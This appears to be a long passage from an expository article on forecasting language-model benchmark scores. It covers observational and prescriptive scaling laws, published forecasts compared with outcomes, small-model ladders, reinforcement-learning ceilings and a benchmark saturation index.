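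Single tasks were harder to predict than averages. For more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks the error was below 10 percent, but for some it was much larger, especially among multiple-choice tasks. An average is easier to predict partly because errors cancel. If a forecaster misses each of 25 tasks by about 10 points, and the misses are independent, the error in the average is about 2 points. Sudden jumps in score also tend to occur at different levels of compute for different tasks, so the average across those tasks rises smoothly. Averaging does not remove an error that affects every task, such as a wrong estimate of a model's compute. It also does not help someone who needs to know when models will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

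Epoch AI extended the BIG-Bench curve and estimated that models would pass the human level of about 80 percent at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of scaled compute. It gave a 90 percent chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The fitted curve depends only on loss, so the human level does not affect where it bends.

### Predicting one score from others

A model's compute predicts its scores poorly when developers differ in skill. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a better predictor in the scores themselves. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes.

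The researchers then used principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. The first sum, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation among models, and the first three for about 97 percent. Their scaling law has two parts:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = β × capability + α

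The constants θ and ν vary by family because some developers gain more capability from the same compute, while β and α are the same for all families. Capability here is a list of three numbers, and β contains a weight for each. Within each family, the first sum rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 for Llama-2 but by only 0.13 for OPT, an older family also from Meta.

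Ruan and colleagues tested the law on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted it to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model, then predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the law to even smaller models and left a mathematics benchmark out of the capability measure, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy. The table gives the typical error in points, which is the square root of their reported mean squared error.

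| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth S-curves. Earlier studies had only a few models spread over a huge range of compute, so a steep curve could easily look like a jump.

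The method also worked for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues hid the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of agent tasks, and predicted them from weaker models with a typical error of about 1.5 points. On a second set of tasks, the error for GPT-4 was 6 points. With only two models in the first test and one in the second, these results give little evidence about how often such predictions fail.

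All of these predictions start from a model's results on other tests, which nobody has until the model exists, so forecasting next year's scores requires first guessing next year's capability. The study also cannot show where scores level off, because its formula fixes the ceiling at 100 percent, although the floor is adjustable. The capability measure will itself stop rising once models reach the top of all eight common benchmarks.

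### A curve along the top of the crowd

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. The answer depends heavily on post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or work through problems. Many groups post-train the same base model in their own ways and get very different results. The researchers used about 5,000 post-trained models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and tested another 2,400 themselves.

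An average over all these models would mostly describe mediocre ones, and the single best result may be a fluke or worse. One model with 1 billion parameters, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult selection of BIG-Bench tasks. The next best model built on the same base scored 36 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the reason, but they wanted a method that such cases could not distort. They therefore fitted a curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 percent of models with similar compute exceed:

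98th-percentile score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀(compute))

This is the logistic formula with a floor of y₀ and an asymptote of y₀ + L. The fitting procedure multiplies each model's distance from the curve by 0.98 if the model lies above it and by 0.02 if it lies below, then minimizes the total. Because distances above the curve count 49 times as much, the best-fitting curve has about one model in 50 above it.

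The researchers divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, and each of the next three quarters, through March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. If nothing had changed, 98 percent of the new models would lie on or below the old curve. The actual share differed from 98 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. These errors are in the share of models, not in test scores. An error of 2.2 points could mean that 4.2 percent of new models beat the curve, about twice the expected 2 percent.

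Compute therefore helps to predict the best scores, but the test does not establish the shape of the curve. A more flexible curve did almost as well, with an error of 2.4 points, and its formula also forces it to flatten below 100 percent. The researchers compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the test shows how stable the curve was over a few months but not whether it can predict the scores of models with more compute than any before them.

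The curve was stable on four of the six benchmarks, with errors of no more than 2 points from one period to the next. These were BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR, a test of reasoning in several steps. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection from mathematics contests, too many new models scored above the old curve. IFEval, a test of following instructions, showed a weaker shift of the same kind. For the models that the researchers tested themselves, some from as late as March 2026, the old curves still marked the upper limit on most tasks, but not in mathematics, where the improvement came mainly from models with a lot of compute.

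For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the fitted curves give these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% |
| MuSR | 54% |
| GPQA | 42% |

These numbers reflect what people had achieved with downloadable models at one level of compute, under the leaderboard's test conditions. They are not limits on AI in general. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, scores far above 42 percent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA questions.

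The contrast between mathematics and knowledge is clearest at a fixed model size. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second formula, in which the log-odds of the 98th-percentile score depend on the number of parameters and the release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period their data cover, while on MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15 to 52 percent. This is probably because post-training can teach a small model how to work through a problem but adds much less to what the model knows. Base models, which have had no post-training, already scored close to the best post-trained models with the same compute on MMLU-Pro, but they scored far lower on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

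The researchers conclude that small models are close to the limit on MATH Level 5, while larger ones keep their advantage on MMLU-Pro. That is right in percentage points, but in log-odds size made more difference on MATH Level 5. By the end of the period, an increase of one unit on the paper's logarithmic scale of size added 0.76 to the log-odds on MATH Level 5 and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. This would raise a MATH Level 5 score from 94 to 97 percent and an MMLU-Pro score from 52 to 63 percent. Size still made a large difference on MATH Level 5, where it halved the failures, but the gain in points was small because the score could rise by at most 6.

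Contamination could also have pushed up the mathematics scores, so Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of it in leading models. They compared results on two tests: MATH-500, which is older than all the models in the sample, and the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, which took place in February 2025. Only models released after that date could have seen the AIME questions in training. If they had, their AIME scores should be higher than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The researchers fitted

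log-odds(AIME) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after the contest, otherwise 0)

and found a positive γ in a sample of 90 results. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time, so they report no clear evidence of contamination and say that a modest effect is possible. The check has blind spots in both directions. If newer models had also seen more of the MATH-500 questions, both scores would rise together and γ would stay small. If newer training methods happened to help more with AIME than with MATH-500, γ would be positive without any contamination.

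### What else changes along with compute

The eight GPT-3 models came from one developer and one training method. In larger collections, models with more compute also tend to be newer, and their developers had more data and better techniques. In a curve fitted to such models, all of the resulting gains appear to come from compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points by itself, better techniques add 5 points a year, and developers take two years to increase compute tenfold. The fitted curve will rise by 18 points for each tenfold increase. It will predict well as long as these trends continue together. If spending stalls while techniques keep improving, or techniques stall while spending keeps growing, its predictions will be wrong.

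A change of technique can also make the whole curve steeper. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to the same models' scores on grade-school word problems, one for direct answers and one for chain of thought, in which the models wrote out their reasoning first. For a model as capable as a Llama-2 model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the direct-answer curve gives a score of about 18 percent and the chain-of-thought curve about 64 percent. A forecast based only on direct answers would have badly underestimated what such a model could do.

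A ceiling fitted to published models may not hold for later ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new type of training or model design could raise the attainable score at any given level of compute. Their method would detect this only after too many new models had scored above the old curve, as happened in mathematics. They also note that the curve reflects only the models that people chose to report. If it flattens at 60 percent, that is evidence only about the methods in use at the time.

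### Forecasts made in advance

In a back-test, the analyst usually knows the later scores when choosing the formula. Forecasts published in advance are a stricter test, whether they come from a formula or from human judgement.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind for MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. The forecasters predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7 percent, but it was 50.3 percent. One Google model, Minerva, accounted for nearly all of the rise from the previous record of about 7 percent.

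Forecasts for the following year were more mixed. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their central estimate for MMLU, made in July 2022, was 72.5 percent, and the result fell far outside their expected range. Steinhardt's own forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did a little better than Steinhardt. In a separate tournament, generalists with strong forecasting records at first gave a 95 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55 percent, but models passed that level a year early.

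Steinhardt, who had published the reasoning behind the forecasts, later estimated what caused the 18-point rise on MATH. GPT-4's larger size, larger training dataset and better balance between the two accounted for perhaps 11 points. Training it to write solutions step by step added about 8, and using less specialised mathematical text lowered the score by about 1. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that close to half of the gain came from a technique that a curve based on compute would not have included.

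*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six formulas before choosing one. Two predict a benchmark score directly, either from training compute or from release date. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, then convert it into a score with a logistic curve. That measure is either the first weighted sum from Ruan and colleagues or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

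The researchers back-tested the formulas on 38 models by predicting the best score at each point in time. The table gives the typical error in points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 20 | 9.5 |
| Weighted sum of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8 |

The two best formulas start from the release date, which reflects better techniques as well as growing compute. Some test periods lasted only about two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

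Pimpale and colleagues then used the formula based on dates and Elo ratings to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They made separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation, the effort put into improving a model's performance with better prompts, tools and supporting software. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, better elicitation raised the share of tasks Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from about 33 percent with their simple set-up to 62 percent with the best public one.

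At about the same time, 421 people gave forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. In the table below, the figures from Pimpale and colleagues assume high elicitation, except those for RE-Bench, for which they had only low-elicitation data. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

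| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Median survey answer | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, soon 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | | 60% | 73% |
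| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | | 40% | 41% |

The formula and the survey both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by 6 or 7 points and underestimated it on Cybench by 16 to 20. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right, while the formula was far too low. The low-elicitation forecasts were lower, at 54 percent for SWE-bench Verified and 55 percent for Cybench.

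Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they were fitted mostly to models from before the spread of reasoning models, which use extra computation to think before answering. They expected models to reach the expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached it about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but an interval of nearly eight years is a weak test of the forecast. The result is also uncertain because it comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

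The formula may have overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified partly because it assumed they would eventually approach 100 percent. When Epoch AI ran many models on the test, 87 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. The formula therefore predicted that a single system would soon solve as many tasks as all those models had together. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held the best score down to 81 percent, because it estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of tasks are faulty. It considers real failures or chance more likely.

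Pimpale and colleagues put the maximum RE-Bench score at 1.67, while Epoch AI got 1.82 by averaging the limits for the individual tasks. Some people in the survey predicted scores above both.

The survey's participants forecast Cybench scores poorly because they relied on their own judgement. Some expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that does well on a cybersecurity test may look dangerous. Others said the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks, but their forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's.

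Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, has overestimated progress in some forecasts and underestimated it in others. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she judged that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert that long. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about 5 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. Within weeks of her January forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, also on Planned Obsolescence, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

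She also doubted that anyone would be able to measure the outcome. The test had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. The 95 percent interval around its 12-hour estimate already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

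## Experiments that train models at several sizes

Published models differ in other ways besides scale. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers can train a series of small models that differ only in scale and use the results to predict the score of a much larger model. They then train the larger model and compare its score with the prediction.

### An early forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early forecast of this kind. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company predicted its results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the formula

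average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the training compute, and α and k are constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph only for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

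The method works only if every model solves every problem at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The forecast therefore covered only problems that small models could already sometimes solve. It also predicted an average of the logarithms of pass rates, which can differ greatly from the ordinary score. If a model has a pass rate of 1 percent on one problem and 100 percent on another, its ordinary average is 50.5 percent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10 percent.

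### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

Many later studies first predict a model's loss, then convert it into a score. In the clearest example, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues wanted to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion.

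The researchers built a "ladder" of 16 small models by training four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four different amounts of text each. The ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two large models. The tests were multiple-choice. The researchers calculated each model's loss on the text of every option and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer, so the model did not have to write one.

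For each test, they first fitted the loss on the correct answers:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. They then fitted an S-curve that converts this loss into a score:

score = a/(1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

The second fit had about 1,400 data points because copies of the small models were saved throughout training. A large model's score is predicted by putting its N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

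| Test | 7B model: predicted | 7B model: actual | 13B model: predicted | 13B model: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
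| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The predictions for the first four tests were within about 2 points of the real scores. The MMLU prediction is the most impressive, because the largest ladder model had scored only about 35 percent. On the two ARC tests, the predictions were 8 to 11 points too low. The first formula had overestimated the loss, and the second had underestimated the score that goes with a given loss, so both errors lowered the predictions. On ARC-Easy, the two large models scored 84.6 and 87.2, but their predicted scores were 76.6 and 77.2, a rise so small that a forecaster could have taken it for a plateau.

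The two formulas together also imply a ceiling, the score that corresponds to a loss of E. It would be unwise to rely much on this ceiling, because the top of the curve partly reflects an assumption by Bhagia and colleagues. To keep the fit from failing on noisy tests, they added an artificial data point that pairs zero loss with a perfect score.

They tried to tell in advance which predictions would fail by measuring how much the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated over its last ten saved copies. Across ten tests, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to score for the 7B model. Without Winogrande, which had both the most noise and by far the largest error, the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.3. The researchers had left Winogrande and one other test out of the main results because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily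 with scale, so the eight tests in the table are a somewhat favourable selection.

Using less compute for the ladder made the predictions less accurate. The predicted MMLU score was off by about half a point when the ladder used about 3 percent of the 7B model's compute, and by about 6 points when it used 0.1 percent.

### How often scores follow a simple trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such regular behaviour is, using results from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024). Gadre and colleagues had trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted a large model's average error on 17 tests to within 1 percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of its compute. They chose the 17 from a set of 46 because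 small models already scored well above chance on them, and they acknowledged that single tests were harder to predict.

Lourie and colleagues examined all 46. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, scores closely followed a straight line once they had applied a simple transformation to the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

| Group | What happens as loss improves |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores get worse |
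| Nonmonotonic | Scores change direction, for example falling and then rising |
| Noisy | Scores improve, but with large fluctuations |
| Trendless | Scores show no clear change |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay flat and then rise sharply |

The 39 percent figure leaves out some tests on which models improved. The breakthrough group, for example, includes S-curves, which the researchers count as irregular because the flat early part gives a forecaster little to extrapolate from. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the trendless tests may have been too hard for every model in the sample. The result is strong evidence that forecasters can't assume a simple trend on a new test, but it gives little information about where scores eventually level off.

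The trend also depended on seemingly minor choices, such as which common sample of text researchers used to measure the loss of models trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections that consist mostly of web text. When they measured loss on C4, models with equal loss scored about the same on HellaSwag, whichever collection they had learned from. Measuring the same models' loss on computer code instead left their test scores unchanged but made the C4 models appear much better relative to their loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection appeared better.

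Research groups can also get different curves for the same test. Ten of the 46 tests appear in another study that used some of the same training text, and the trends differed on three of them. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study and rose smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

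### Fitting scores directly

A group at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute:

−ln(score) = A/C^α

Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The formula closely resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, but it applies to the score for a whole benchmark. It produces an S-curve from only two constants. For example, if a model scores 10 percent and each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the score, the next four scores will be 32, 56, 75 and 87 percent.

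The researchers ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2 points, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to nearly 6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. When they tried the two-step method on their own data, its average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, while the direct formula's was 1.5 in the same comparison. They attribute the larger error to errors in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted score. The more flexible formula of Caballero and colleagues fitted the lower-compute runs more closely but predicted the higher-compute ones slightly less well.

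These results conflict less with the 39 percent figure than the two titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and a single training method, and they ignored runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They report that predictions become reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance because the text contained too little of either. So both groups found that regular curves depend on the test, the training data and the range of scale. A forecaster with only small models may still not know how much more compute is needed before predictions become reliable.

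The formula assumes that scores can reach 100 percent, so it is also no evidence that they can. The researchers offer a version with a lower maximum score for benchmarks with faulty questions.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) tries to get more information out of small models by giving them varying amounts of help with the questions. It reports that scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without it. Its method, which fits scores to both the amount of help and scale, predicted the largest models' unaided scores with a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary fit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula can cover tests on which scores rise, level off or fall, so it trains a neural network on the past score curves of published models. The network's average error on 66 tests was 2.0 percent, compared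 with 3.6 percent for logistic curves.

### Very small models and careful tuning

Some of the irregularity may come from poor experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters. Training one that small takes under an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU). Other researchers had found the results of such small models too erratic to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues attribute this mainly to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of text.

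In one study, researchers fitted curves for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 random combinations of settings at each size, they found no regular curve. With 64 combinations they found a curve, but it predicted the larger models' losses poorly. With 256, the predictions were accurate. Small models need more searching because fewer settings suit them. Only 8 percent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings may therefore see bends and jumps in the curve that are not caused by scale.

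The study also adds to the evidence from Du and colleagues that models with equal loss get about the same scores if their training data is the same. This held for two model designs on several easy tests. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern for average scores on five tests, even when some models were trained on repeated or paraphrased text. Researchers can therefore use loss to choose between designs without predicting any particular score.

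This only partly resolves the dispute, because the 2026 study accepts the earlier finding that most test scores do not follow a simple trend, and it offers no way to predict them. It also warns that comparisons based on loss become unreliable when the training data changes, and changing the data is one of the main ways developers improve their models.

Their results on long-range extrapolation are the most relevant to plateaus. They repeated the whole fitting procedure with independent sets of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged further out, because estimates of E, the loss that remains at unlimited scale, varied widely. The researchers conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten.

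### Measuring a ceiling in reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring where a score levels off. It studies a form of post-training in which a model makes many attempts at problems with answers that a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The early comparisons took about 4,000 GPU-hours each, later ones 16,000, and the longest run 100,000.

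The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of the training set. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of them 16 times, and they recorded the share of correct answers. They fitted this pass rate to the compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute. Far beyond C_mid, doubling the compute divides the remaining gap to A by about 2^B, which is nearly 4 for the standard run in the table below.

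| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Mathematics and code together, scored on mathematics | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Mathematics and code together, scored on code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

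Three repeats of the standard run gave values of A within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The gains from larger batches, longer answers and a larger model exceed 0.02. Larger batches and longer answers slow early progress, so a developer who compared only short runs would reject them.

Khatri and colleagues also tested many details of the training method. Two changes to a basic recipe raised the ceiling substantially. One was a different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into adjustments to the model. The other was more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. This helps because separate programs generate the answers and update the model, and rounding differences between them can distort the training. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards and how to average the loss over many answers,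 mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. A method that left the processors idle less often also made training faster, with little change in the ceiling.

However, this division depends on the other training choices. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time. Nearly all the resulting ceilings were the same within the margin of error, even without the more precise arithmetic. Going back to the older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed A. A fix can therefore raise the ceiling of a weak recipe without raising that of a strong one that already avoids the problem.

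### How well early points predicted the end of a run

For the 100,000-hour run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when scores rise quickly in a different pattern. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the curve closely. They predicted the larger model's results up to 45,000 hours with similar success, using the first 16,000 hours.

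These predictions were easier than the number of hours suggests. According to the fitted curve, the long run had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98 percent by 100,000. The pass rate could rise by at most about 3 points in the second half, which is not much more than the margin of error. In the 16,000-hour runs with the standard recipe, the model had made about 90 percent of its gain by the halfway point, where the fit ended. The tests show that training stayed stable and that scores did not start rising quickly again, but not that the ceiling can be predicted from the steep part of the curve.

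The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same stretch of the long run, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, a perfect pass rate. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's estimate fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's was still 0.645. They prefer the S-curve because its estimate is stable and the run did flatten near 0.65. But the two formulas become almost identical at high compute, so their estimates differ mainly because they treat the early points differently.

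Less stable training recipes did not follow the curve. In one based on the Chinese company DeepSeek's method, training became unstable after about 6,000 hours because too many answers ran over the length limit. When a score stops rising for this reason, the cause is a fault in the training, and extra compute may even lower the score.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the S-curve a harder test by comparing it with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on mathematics problems alone and once with some programming problems added. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. Over the first 200 steps the two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable, and there was no clear sign of which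 run would flatten. By step 350, the mathematics-only run had stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while the mixed run had flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for tests of coding and planning than for mathematics.

### What the fitted ceiling limits

The asymptote A is the score one model would approach if developers kept applying one recipe to one set of problems, not a limit on what AI can do with those problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it by changing the numerical precision, the batch size, the length of the answers or the model. Their larger model also surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The fit doesn't measure human performance.

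The ceiling also depends on earlier training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where experiments take little compute. They trained models on records of human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. In another experiment, with a language model trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster improvement. Most of their runs ended before the curve flattened, so they fitted straight lines and did not estimate a ceiling.

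Khatri and colleagues drew their 1,000 test problems from the same collection as the training problems, which makes the curve smoother but a weaker guide to performance on other tasks. Some runs with small batches kept improving on these problems after their scores on separate benchmarks had stalled, so the benchmarks alone would have made it look as if training had stopped working.

A model with a ceiling of 61 percent may still be able to solve every problem in the test, because the pass rate is an average over repeated attempts. It could reach 61 percent by solving each problem on about six attempts in ten. Cheng and colleagues tested a model on a planning task called BoxNet. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 3.8 percent of single attempts, but it solved 34 percent of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. After training on mathematics, the figures rose to 9.9 and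 51 percent.

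## Surveys of leaderboards and audits of test questions

A fitted curve misleads when its ceiling is wrong, and early scores give little information about where the ceiling is. Researchers can instead compare the leading models' scores on many benchmarks to see how often those scores have bunched together. They can also check a benchmark's questions one by one to see how many a faultless solver could get right.

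### Measuring saturation on 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used their definition of saturation to calculate a score for 60 text-based benchmarks. They started with 61 reports that OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and other developers had published since 2022, and kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added other widely cited tests and a few more to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The sample therefore over-represents popular tests.

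For each benchmark, they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divided the gap between them by its standard error. The saturation index S follows from that ratio, R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

S = e^(−R²)

Here n_eff is the effective number of questions. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the random error, and it falls toward 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call saturation high if S is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

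These counts depend heavily on n_eff, which the researchers set to the square root of the actual number of questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 95 and 93 percent.

| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the full sample) | 0.34 points | 5.96 | effectively 0 |
| 100 (the square root) | 3.4 points | 0.60 | 0.70 |
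| 1 (no allowance for test size) | 34 points | 0.06 | 0.996 |

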